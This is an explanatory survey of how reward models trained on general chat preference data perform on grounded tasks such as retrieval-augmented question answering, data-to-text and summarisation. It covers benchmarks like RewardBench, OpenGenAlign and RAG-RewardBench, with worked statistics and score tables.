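# How well reward models trained on general preference data transfer to grounded generation tasks

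## What is a reward model, and when is a task grounded?

A reward model scores or ranks answers to a prompt in place of a human judge. Most reward models are language models with a small modification. Developers need them because training a language model takes far more judgements than people could give. The model being trained, known as the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also use reward models without changing the policy's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers also use scores to filter training data.

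Most open reward models are trained on preferences about chat, reasoning, coding and safety. People often give language models the narrower task of writing an answer based on a text in the prompt, such as a news article to summarise or a set of search results. Whether a reward model trained on general preferences can judge these answers is an empirical question, and the evidence is easy to misread without some definitions.

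### Learning from pairs

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person or a strong language model reads a prompt and two answers and chooses the better one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers usually copy an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training then adjusts the model so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

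The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. The loss for one pair, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the annotator's choice:

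loss = −ln sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the chosen answer scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3, the difference is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, which is the model's probability for the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the model's probability for that choice would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the training step would push the two scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

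The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.1 and 11.3 also give 0.69, so a single score means little by itself, and nothing in the loss makes scores comparable across prompts. The loss is also the same whether the annotator preferred an answer for its accuracy, friendliness or length. If the accurate answers in the data also tend to be the well-written ones, a model can reach a low loss by scoring writing quality.

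Training a reward model takes fairly little work. In *OpenGenAlign*, which presents a preference dataset for long answers based on supplied text, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made one pass over 33,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 500 updates, on four GPUs.

### Discriminative, generative and implicit reward models

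A model that gives each answer a single number, like the one above, is a discriminative reward model. It scores each answer separately, and someone then checks which score is higher. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of reward models for answers based on retrieved documents, distinguishes this design from two others.

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers and writes which is better. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models write a rationale or critique before the verdict. This takes more computation than producing one number, but a person can inspect the text. An ordinary chat model can do this with a suitable prompt, so GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini appear in rankings alongside models trained only for scoring.

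An implicit reward model is a by-product of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities then serve as scores. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

where π is the model after DPO, π_ref is the model before it, β is a constant fixed in training, and Z depends on the prompt alone. Z therefore cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. If DPO made answer A four times as likely as before and answer B twice as likely, A wins, and with β at 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07. An answer can have a low probability and still win, since the score measures the change and not the level.

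Implicit reward models are easy to obtain because developers have released many DPO-trained chat models, but Lambert and colleagues found that they performed inconsistently. Tülu-2-DPO-70B scored a respectable 76.1 overall on their benchmark but only 52.8 on the part made from older preference test sets, where the discriminative models near the top of the table scored between 71 and 76.

### Accuracy, and what guessing would score

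The standard measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. Random guessing gives 50%. The size of the margin does not matter, so a pair scored 2.1 to 1.3 counts the same as one scored 2.1 to 2.0.

Generative reward models need a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy because their verdict can depend on which answer comes first in the prompt. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of language models as judges, has each pair judged twice, with the order swapped the second time. Consistent accuracy counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A judge that guesses at random each time is right twice with probability ½ × ½, so the chance level is 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0% on consistent accuracy,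 though it would score 50% on ordinary accuracy if the better answer came first half the time.

Neither measure can be calculated exactly from the other. If a generative model is right in 80% of all single readings, its consistent accuracy can be anywhere between 60% and 80%, depending on whether it makes mistakes on the same pairs in both orders. A discriminative model scores each answer separately, so the order doesn't affect its accuracy. A table that compares a discriminative model's pairwise accuracy with a generative model's consistent accuracy is therefore somewhat unfair to the generative model.

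Some benchmarks, such as RewardBench 2 (described below), also have a chance level of 25%, but for the unrelated reason that they offer four answers, one of which is right.

### What general preference data contain

Zhang and colleagues list the size and subject of the datasets that developers most often draw on:

| Dataset | Size | What the preferences concern |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | 161,000 | Chat: helpfulness and harmlessness |
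| UltraFeedback (2024) | 64,000 | Chat: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness, instruction following |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 10,000 | Chat: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, verbosity, complexity |
| Skywork-Reward-80K v0.2 (2024) | 80,000 | Chat, format bias, safety |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | 40,000 | General chat, several languages, coding |

People labelled HH-RLHF and HelpSteer3, while a language model supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback. The Skywork set is a selection from other datasets, chosen to produce reward models that do well on existing benchmarks. Its first version did this partly by accident, because some of its pairs overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. The developers removed 4,957 such pairs for version 0.2, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). General preference datasets have since grown much larger. *Patterning in Practice* (2026)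 mentions a successor to the Skywork set with 40 million pairs.

"Truthfulness" and "correctness" appear in the table, so factual accuracy does play a part in these data. But a prompt in a chat dataset seldom comes with a document to check the answer against, so the annotator has to rely on knowledge from elsewhere. Some preference data do come with source texts. The same list includes 93,000 summarisation comparisons from OpenAI and 20,000 comparisons of answers based on web pages, both older than everything in the table, but such data have not been a large part of the usual mixtures. The collection of 700,000 pairs from which Zhang and colleagues drew their own general training data has eight named sources, and neither of these is among them.

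### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Developers of general reward models mostly compare their work on RewardBench and its successor. The original has 2,985 prompts in four main sections. *Chat* contains easy comparisons, such as between answers from a strong and a weak model. In *Chat Hard*, the rejected answer often looks good but responds to a slightly different request. *Safety* covers refusals of dangerous prompts and needless refusals of harmless ones. *Reasoning* pairs correct code or mathematics with faulty versions. A fifth section, *Prior Sets*, has half the weight of the others and combines four older test sets, including OpenAI's summarisation data. RewardBench therefore contains some grounded material, but summarisation accounts for less than 3% of the final score under the published weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave the fifth section out of the averages for their own models.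 Jin and colleagues put the average prompt length at 47, far shorter than a prompt that includes retrieved documents.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. Each prompt normally comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer stays on the question) and ties. The ties domain tests whether a model scores all the correct answers to a question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" above all the wrong ones, without strongly preferring any one correct answer.

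Of the six, factuality comes closest to grounding, but it is still far from it because it tests whether an answer is true in the world. One published example asks for the basic differences between Test cricket and one-day cricket, and a rejected answer includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. The prompt doesn't include the rules, so a reward model must know something about cricket to mark this answer down. The labels also depend on outside knowledge, since they come from two language models that had to agree on whether each answer was accurate.

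Scores on both benchmarks are now high. In 2024 the best open model on RewardBench, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0; INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B later reported 95.0. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists QRM-Gemma-2-27B third and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 fourth on the leaderboard as of September 2025. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' table, 84.1, with 84.6 on factuality and 66.3 on precise instruction following. Newer methods have overtaken the Skywork models on particular skills. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that judges answers against learned criteria scored 81.9 on precise instruction following, compared with 64.1 for a Skywork model. The Skywork model still had the highest average over three general benchmarks, 90.3 against 87.2.

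### Grounded generation

Grounded generation means writing an answer that a source text supplied in the prompt must support. Four tasks make up most of it.

- **Retrieval-augmented generation:** a search system finds documents relevant to a question, and the language model answers from them.
- **Data-to-text:** the source is a structured record, and the model turns it into prose.
- **Summarisation:** the source is an article or report, and the model shortens it.
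- **Long-form question answering:** the model writes an explanation of several sentences or more, usually from several passages and often with references to them.

The categories overlap, since a long-form answer often rests on retrieved passages. In all of them, the prompt includes source text for the model to use. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) used two templates for the same questions. One contains only the question. The other contains an instruction to use the information in the documents and the warning "Don't try to make up an answer", followed by the documents and the question. With the second template, declining to answer can be the best response, because the documents may not contain what the user wants to know. This abstention differs from the refusals in general safety data, where the model declines because the request is harmful.

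Zhang and colleagues' data-to-text prompts give the model a restaurant's entry in JSON, a format for structured data, and ask for an overview based only on that entry. If the entry gives a closing time of 9 pm, one answer might describe the place warmly and fluently but say that it stays open until 10 pm, while a plainer answer lists the main facts and says that it closes at 9 pm. The plainer answer is better, but a judge can establish this only by looking at the entry, because neither the wording of "open until 10 pm" nor general knowledge of restaurants would reveal the mistake. A reward model that scored the fluent answer 2.1 and the plain one 1.3 would assign a probability of 0.69 to the wrong choice.

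Real pairs rarely differ only in faithfulness. The labels in *OpenGenAlign* come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model instructed to give the most weight to unsupported claims and completeness, then to concision and the citing of sources. If two descriptions of the restaurant both gave 9 pm but one left out the address, the label would depend on that omission. A reward model's accuracy on such a test therefore measures how often it agrees with an overall judgment that only partly reflects faithfulness.

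### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if the source text supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. Suppose the source is a record that lists a restaurant's closing time as 9 pm, but the restaurant started staying open until 10 pm last month and nobody updated the record. The answer "closes at 9 pm" is faithful even though it is now false, while "open until 10 pm" is true but unfaithful because the record doesn't support it.

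There are good reasons to prefer the answer that matches the record, even when the record is wrong. The user asked for a description of the record. A business that deploys such a system can correct a wrong record, but it can't easily correct what a language model learned in training. The model also usually has no information about the new hours, so an answer that departs from the record is right only by luck. Zhang and colleagues explicitly adopt the rule that the answer should follow the source when the source contradicts what the model learned in training.

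Not every grounded test works this way. One part of *RAG-RewardBench* tests conflicting evidence, using counterfactual documents that Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o write. The better answer is the one that sticks to the true facts. In the restaurant case, this would mean adding a second, false document that says 10 pm. Both answers would then have some support in the prompt, so checking for support can't determine which is better. The judge needs outside knowledge or a way to tell which document to trust. A reward model that relied heavily on memorized facts could do well here and badly on a pair where the right answer follows an outdated record. Tests called "grounded" can therefore favor opposite behavior, and RewardBench 2's factuality domain, which provides no source, measures something different from either.

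### When a low score means failed transfer

A reward model learns from a finite set of examples and must then score text unlike any of them. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this gets harder during reinforcement learning, because the policy's answers drift further from those the reward model was trained on. General reward models score lower on grounded tests than on RewardBench, but we should expect some loss of accuracy on a new kind of task, so the size of the difference is a poor measure of how much the source text contributes to it.

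A reward model could score lower on a grounded test because the test's response pairs are harder. Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and source texts play no part in the drop. Guessing also scores lower on RewardBench 2, but a drop remains after adjusting for that. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scores 94.4 on RewardBench and 76.7 on RewardBench 2, which puts it 89% and roughly 69% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

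Disagreement among annotators can also keep a reward model's score low. Lambert and colleagues note that it limits accuracy to somewhere between 60% and 70% on some older preference test sets, including OpenAI's summarisation data. No reward model can be expected to do much better on such a set, whatever its training data. The underlying language model may also be too weak to follow a long document, in which case better preference data would not help much.

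General preference data also varies. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same Llama 3.1 8B model on two general mixtures, Skywork and Tulu. The best Skywork model scored 62.5 on factuality and 92.3 on focus, while the best Tulu model scored 75.4 and 76.2. A poor result from one reward model may therefore be due to its particular mixture.

A controlled comparison separates these explanations by changing only the preference data and keeping the base model, training recipe and test the same. In one such comparison, Zhang and colleagues added their grounded pairs to 50,000 general ones, which raised accuracy on their own test from 74.0% to 86.0%. Part of that gain may come from learning how o3 judges, since the added pairs and the test share sources and o3 annotated both. This is still the right design, because a low score on a grounded test shows failed transfer only if a comparable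 model trained on grounded preferences does better on the same test. The question is how often that happens, by how much, and on which judgements.

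## How much accuracy is lost on question answering, data-to-text and summarisation?

*OpenGenAlign*, which Zhang, Song and colleagues first published as *RAG-Reward* (2025), measures this loss most directly. General reward models that choose correctly on about 93% of RewardBench pairs do so on about 75% of OpenGenAlign's test pairs. Some of that 18-point difference may come from harder pairs or unreliable labels rather than from the move to grounded tasks.

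### How Zhang and colleagues built the test

The prompts come from three existing collections: WebGLM, which pairs questions with web passages; Yelp's restaurant entries; and XSum, a set of BBC news articles for summarisation. For each prompt, two language models drawn at random from a pool of 12 each wrote an answer. In the first edition, the pool ranged from small open models, such as Llama-2 and Mistral models, to GPT-4, because Zhang and colleagues wanted both weak and strong answers.

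o3 then compared the two answers and voted three times on each pair, under instructions that rank unsupported claims and completeness above the other criteria. The finished dataset has 33,000 training pairs and 1,500 test pairs.

In the earlier versions, titled *RAG-Reward*, GPT-4o labelled pairs of answers by judging each criterion separately. The answer that won more criteria became the chosen one, and Zhang and colleagues discarded ties. Every criterion therefore had the same weight, so a restaurant description with an invented closing time could lose on unsupported claims, win on completeness and concision, and enter the data as the better answer. This can't have happened often, since the chosen answers nearly always won on unsupported claims too.

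Zhang and colleagues also checked GPT-4o's consistency by showing it 1,000 of its own verdicts, and it stood by 93.4% of them. This is weak evidence that the labels are good, because a model that sees its earlier verdict may simply repeat it. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on only 71% of pairs, compared with 81% for o3 with the ranked criteria.

### Eight general reward models

The third version tests eight existing reward models. They score between 88.8% and 94.4% on RewardBench but between 72.9% and 78.1% on the grounded pairs, where they do worst on question answering.

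With 1,500 test pairs, a score near 75% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so chance could account for a good part of the five-point spread between the best and worst models. The differences are somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, because all eight models were tested on the same pairs. All eight fall too far below 90% for chance to explain the gap.

### Does a high RewardBench rank predict a high grounded rank?

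Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B are both strong on the RewardBench leaderboard but scored only 69.3% and 71.0% on the grounded pairs. UltraRM-13b scored 78.0%, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as weaker on reasoning and safety. They suggested that reward models trained mainly on reasoning may not transfer to answers based on retrieved text.

Across the eight models in the third version, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench and grounded accuracy, calculated from their published scores, is −0.19 (on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no linear relationship). Without Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, the correlation over the other seven is +0.60, so the results are inconclusive.

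One model can do this because of how the correlation is built. Its sign is the sign of a sum, S, which adds up each model's distance from the average on one test multiplied by its distance from the average on the other. Adding an eighth model to seven changes the sum as follows:

S(eight models) = S(seven models) + ⅞ · a · b

where a and b are the eighth model's distances from the averages of the other seven on the two tests. The sum is positive for seven models and negative for eight, so a · b must be negative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 is above the others' average on one test and below it on the other, by enough to outweigh the pattern among all the rest.

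The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the models, so a single extreme value affects it less. It is +0.10 for all eight models and +0.65 without the outlier. But there is no good reason to exclude that model. It is a general reward model like the rest, and someone choosing a reward model from the RewardBench table could well have picked it.

Both correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few models. The usual 95% interval around −0.19 with eight models runs from about −0.79 to +0.59, and the interval around +0.60 with seven runs from about −0.28 to +0.93. Both include zero, and they overlap over most of their length. With eight models, a correlation would have to be above 0.71 or below −0.71 to reach the conventional threshold for significance. All eight models also lie within six points of each other on RewardBench, and such a narrow range tends to hide a relationship.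 The data are compatible with RewardBench being useless for choosing among top models on grounded tasks, and also with it being a fairly good guide.

### Why 93% against 75% is not the transfer loss

RewardBench pairs often have a clear winner, but the two responses in a grounded pair may be about equally good. Even an excellent judge would then disagree with some of o3's labels, whether or not the prompt included a source text.

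Scores also fall on RewardBench 2, which hardly involves source texts. Malik and colleagues published results for four of the eight reward models, which scored from 72.8% to 76.7%, similar to the scores on grounded tasks. This similarity could mean that difficulty explains the whole drop, but the scores don't prove it.

That conclusion goes too far, because the two benchmarks measure accuracy differently. RewardBench scores single pairs, while RewardBench 2 counts a model as correct only if it prefers the one right answer to all three wrong ones. A model that scores 75% on RewardBench 2 may still have beaten two of the three wrong answers in each case it failed, so its pairwise accuracy could be anywhere from 75% to about 92% (75 + 25 × ⅔), setting aside the ties domain, which has its own scoring rule. In pairwise terms, the drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 could therefore be anything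 from about 1 point to 18. Difficulty could explain nearly all of the grounded shortfall or almost none of it, and we can't tell which by comparing benchmarks.

### Changing only the preference data

The controlled comparison avoids this problem. Adding the grounded pairs to 50,000 general ones raised accuracy on the grounded test from 74.0% to 86.0%, which cut mistakes on the 1,500 test pairs from about 390 to about 210. Sampling error on this difference is at most about 3 points, so the gain is statistically significant.

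RewardBench accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.1%, a change too small to distinguish from zero, so the grounded pairs did not reduce accuracy on general preferences. The general pairs seem to have added almost nothing to accuracy on grounded preferences, since a model trained on the grounded pairs alone scored 85.9%.

The model trained only on general pairs scores 85.4% on RewardBench, below all eight existing models, which score between 89% and 94%. Yet its grounded score of 74.0% is within their range, which suggests that whatever raised their RewardBench scores did little for their accuracy on grounded tasks. Training on a moderately sized grounded dataset improved that accuracy much more.

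The mixed-data model was trained on 83,000 pairs and the general one on only 50,000, so some of the gain could in principle come from having more data of any kind. This is unlikely, because the RewardBench score stayed flat and training on the 33,000 grounded pairs alone gave 85.9%. A control model trained on 83,000 general pairs would have ruled this explanation out.

### Which of the three tasks loses most?

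The 12 points are an average over three tasks. The first edition gives a fuller breakdown, using GPT-4o's labels and 500 test pairs per task. The last row of that breakdown is for a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 35,000 grounded pairs.

| Reward model | Average | Question answering (WebGLM) | Data-to-text (Yelp) | Summarisation (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
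| internlm2-7b-reward | 78.1 | 77.2 | 83.0 | 74.0 |
| UltraRM-13b | 78.0 | 78.8 | 82.0 | 73.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 75.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7b | 77.3 | 75.4 | 82.6 | 74.0 |
| llama-3-tulu-2-8b-uf-mean-rm | 75.1 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 73.2 | 68.6 | 79.0 | 72.0 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 71.0 | 66.4 | 79.0 | 67.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | 70.9 | 66.0 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
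| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 70.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 69.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 69.3 | 67.4 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B-rewardmodel-ft | 68.7 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 70.6 |
| Trained on grounded pairs | 83.8 | 84.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |

General reward models appear to lose the most accuracy on question answering and the least on summarisation. The grounded model, in the last row, beats the average of the eleven general models by 13.4 points on question answering, 10.6 on data-to-text and 6.7 on summarisation. Its leads over the best general model in each column follow the same order, at 6.0, 5.2 and 3.2 points. The general models' average scores alone don't show this pattern, since they are almost equal on question answering (71.4%) and summarisation (71.7%) and higher on data-to-text (77.6%).

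Even a model trained on XSum pairs with the same labeller gets more than a fifth of them wrong, so most of the low score on summarisation is not a transfer loss, or at least not one that this kind of training can recover. This breakdown is less reliable than the controlled comparison because the eleven models differ in base model and training recipe, and each column has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

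### How far the labels can be trusted

Human annotators agreed with o3 on 81% of 300 pairs, and on 77% for WebGLM. The reward model trained on o3's labels matches them more often, on 85.9% of the test pairs, so it may have learned preferences in those labels that have little to do with quality, such as for a certain layout or tone.

It may have, but the numbers don't prove it. Human annotators make mistakes too. Suppose that people and o3 are each right on a share q of the pairs and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

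agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 0.81 gives a q of about 0.89, so a flawless judge would match o3 on 89% of pairs, and a judge could score 85.9% without any special knowledge of o3's habits. If people were always right instead, a flawless judge would match o3 on only 81% of pairs, and the last 5 points of the gain would have to come from something other than better judgement. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how reliable the annotators were, which nobody has measured.

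The first edition looks worse in this respect. People agreed with GPT-4o on 65% of 100 Yelp pairs. By the same formula, a flawless judge would match GPT-4o about 77% of the time, or 85% at the top of the margin of error for so small a sample. The trained reward model matched it 88.2% of the time. Unless the annotators were much less reliable than GPT-4o, the model had learned GPT-4o's particular preferences in restaurant descriptions. The pattern across tasks fits this explanation, since training gained least on summarisation, where people agreed with GPT-4o most often (79%), and more on the other two tasks.

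Zhang and colleagues do not report a direct comparison between the trained reward model and people, which would settle much of this. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports one for a different grounded judgement, whether a model's reasoning is faithful to the information it retrieved. The reward model there learned from labels by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 100 samples it agreed with a human annotator 91% of the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. A reward model can evidently learn from another model's labels without drifting from human judgement. However, the annotator was one of the paper's authors, and a single narrow question leaves less room for taste than an overall preference between two restaurant descriptions.

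### Measurements on other data

Other groups have tested related judgements on material that Zhang and colleagues did not produce. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-RewardBench, a test with source texts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It includes pairs of answers to questions about long documents and pairs of summaries. The models tested are generative reward models or ordinary chat models acting as judges, and guessing would score 50%.

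| Model | RewardBench | Long-document question answering | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 59.3 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 65.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 85.4 | 57.1 | 53.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 84.4 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 84.1 | 56.0 | 62.0 |
| Selene-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 81.5 | 3.0 | 20.0 |

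These drops are much larger than those on *OpenGenAlign*, but they are hard to interpret because a score of 3% is lower than random guessing would give. Models score this low when they fail to give a verdict in the required format on very long inputs, and Tang and colleagues name format failure as a main cause.

The summarisation labels are also doubtful. They come from ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A faithful summary in different words can score lower than an unfaithful one that copies the reference's phrasing, and a reward model that preferred the faithful summary would then count as wrong.

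A preliminary experiment in the same paper tested Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B on questions about a single document, with 150 pairs for each range of lengths. Its accuracy was close to 100% when the text was shorter than 1,000 tokens and below 50% at 4,000. A general reward model can evidently judge a grounded answer when the source is short and one answer matches the reference much better than the other. So a source text in the prompt is probably not enough by itself to make general reward models fail.

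Tang and colleagues also trained several of these models on long-context data that included faithfulness as a criterion. Selene-Mini's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 62.5% on question answering and from 58.0% to 67.0% on summarisation, while its RewardBench score barely changed. Those gains are close to the 12 points on *OpenGenAlign*, though an unknown part of them comes from learning to answer in the right format.

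Discriminative reward models can't fail in that way because they only output a number. Tang and colleagues trained two of them on similar data, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and they gained only about 2 points over the whole benchmark. Tang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the models' already high accuracy and the small amount of new data. If the first reason is the main one, strong discriminative models lose less on grounded tasks than *OpenGenAlign* implies, at least where the labels come from comparing responses with reference answers.

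Human labels for faithfulness alone are rarer. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, used SEAHORSE, a large collection of human ratings of summaries in several languages. He gave language models the same instructions as the human raters and asked whether each summary was attributable to its article. On 7,793 summaries, the models were right 70% to 74% of the time, and their answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.42 to 0.50. A dedicated metric trained on SEAHORSE ratings reached a correlation of 0.59.

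These judges were prompted chat models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, not reward models trained on preference pairs. They also rated one summary at a time, so their accuracy isn't comparable with the pairwise figures above. The result does fit a familiar pattern, in which a generally trained model does worse than a smaller one trained on labels for the task. As with o3, some of the dedicated model's lead may come from having been fitted to its raters' habits.

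Two human raters agree on only 73% of SEAHORSE items, about as often as the language models agree with the human labels. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agree with each other on 89%. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. He leaves open whether language model judges now match dedicated metrics, partly because flaws in the human annotations could be lowering the judges' scores.

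Neither SEAHORSE nor Long-RewardBench includes data-to-text, so the figures for that task come from the Yelp restaurant entries. People and GPT-4o disagreed most on those entries.

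## Which judgements about retrieved documents do general reward models get wrong?

General reward models do worst at recognising when an answer should decline the question because the documents don't contain what the user asked for. They also make many mistakes about citations and show little preference for the shorter of two adequate answers. Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, RAG-RewardBench (December 2024) and ContextualJudgeBench (2025). Both group their answer pairs by the kind of judgement being tested, so an average such as 75% can be broken down by category. Their results differ sharply on how well the same models handle abstention.

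### How Jin and colleagues built RAG-RewardBench

Jin and colleagues used six search systems, including Google, to find documents for questions from 18 datasets. Twenty-four language models, ranging from open models with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered the questions using those documents. Four commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) then scored the answers on criteria such as correctness, faithfulness and logical consistency. Jin and colleagues dropped the prompts on which the four disagreed, averaged the remaining scores, and paired answers whose averages were between one and two points apart, which left 1,485 pairs.

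Jin and colleagues also tried other gaps and found that reward models became more accurate as the gap widened. Scores on the benchmark therefore depend on the chosen gap, and a score of 78% means little as an absolute level of skill. Comparing models on the same pairs is more informative.

In a small check, a graduate-level annotator labelled 50 pairs from each of the six categories. These labels correlated with the benchmark's at 0.84 on average, ranging from 0.74 for multi-hop reasoning to 0.92 for harmlessness. If the labels are two-way choices that split about evenly, a correlation of 0.84 corresponds to agreement on 92% of pairs, well above the 81% for o3 on *OpenGenAlign*.

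The four labelling models did surprisingly badly when Jin and colleagues tested them as reward models on the finished benchmark. GPT-4o scored 69.2%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 64.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku 60.5% and GPT-4o-mini 59.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The models had used detailed criteria when labelling, but the reward-model prompt required them to reply with only "Choose 1" or "Choose 2". That prompt probably explains part of chat models' low accuracy on this benchmark.

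### An example from each category

Jin and colleagues publish one pair per category:

| Category (pairs) | Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (262) | What was Hugh H. Goodwin's rank in the US Navy? | Vice admiral, with a dated list of his promotions | Vice admiral, in a short paragraph |
| Multi-hop reasoning (306) | When was the man born who was presented with a certain performance in New York in 1992? | Takes Mikhail Baryshnikov's name from one document and his birth date from another | Claims that the documents lack the birth date, then gives it |
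| Citation (361) | What is the legal age to own a pistol in Michigan? | Quotes a passage from the documents after each claim | Mentions document numbers without quotations, and contradicts itself about federal dealers |
| Abstention (217) | Who composed "I Bet"? | The documents don't mention the composer | Probably Richard Rodgers, because the documents credit him with another song |
| Conflicting documents (184) | What is the highest mountain in Great Britain? | Ben Nevis, with a warning that four of the documents are wrong | "Mount Glencoe", an invention found in those four documents |
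| Harmlessness (155) | What is my neighbour's political affiliation? | General remarks on voter records and on using them responsibly | Steps for looking the neighbour up |

Some of these labels are debatable. In the citation pair, the first passage quoted in the answer labelled better gives the minimum age for buying long guns, but the question is about pistols. A reward model that checked quotations closely would penalize both answers, and its ranking would depend on which flaw it penalized more.

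The harmlessness category has little to do with grounding. It combines 65 pairs based on harmful questions from XSTest, a safety test, with 90 privacy pairs. In the privacy pairs, the documents contain personal information, the prompt is designed to extract it, and the better answer withholds it.

### Scores on RAG-RewardBench

Jin and colleagues tested 45 reward models. For generative models they averaged the results over both orders of presentation, so guessing gives 50% in every cell of this selection:

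| Reward model | Helpful | Multi-hop | Citation | Abstention | Conflict | Harmless | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 85.9 | 77.1 | 68.1 | 74.2 | 83.2 | 91.6 | 78.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 80.5 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 84.8 | 81.0 | 85.2 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 67.9 | 82.9 | 67.9 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| Self-taught-Evaluator-Llama3.1-70B | 69.8 | 69.0 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 82.1 | 67.7 | 72.3 |
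| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 77.1 | 68.0 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 75.2 | 68.1 | 64.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 77.5 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 71.4 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-RM | 78.6 | 66.0 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 65.8 | 30.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-Athene-RM-8B | 76.7 | 71.6 | 66.2 | 64.5 | 71.7 | 23.2 | 65.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct-v0.1 (implicit) | 66.8 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 12.9 | 54.4 |

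The best model overall, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, is right on 78.3% of pairs. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which reported 95.0 on RewardBench, scores 76.6% here.

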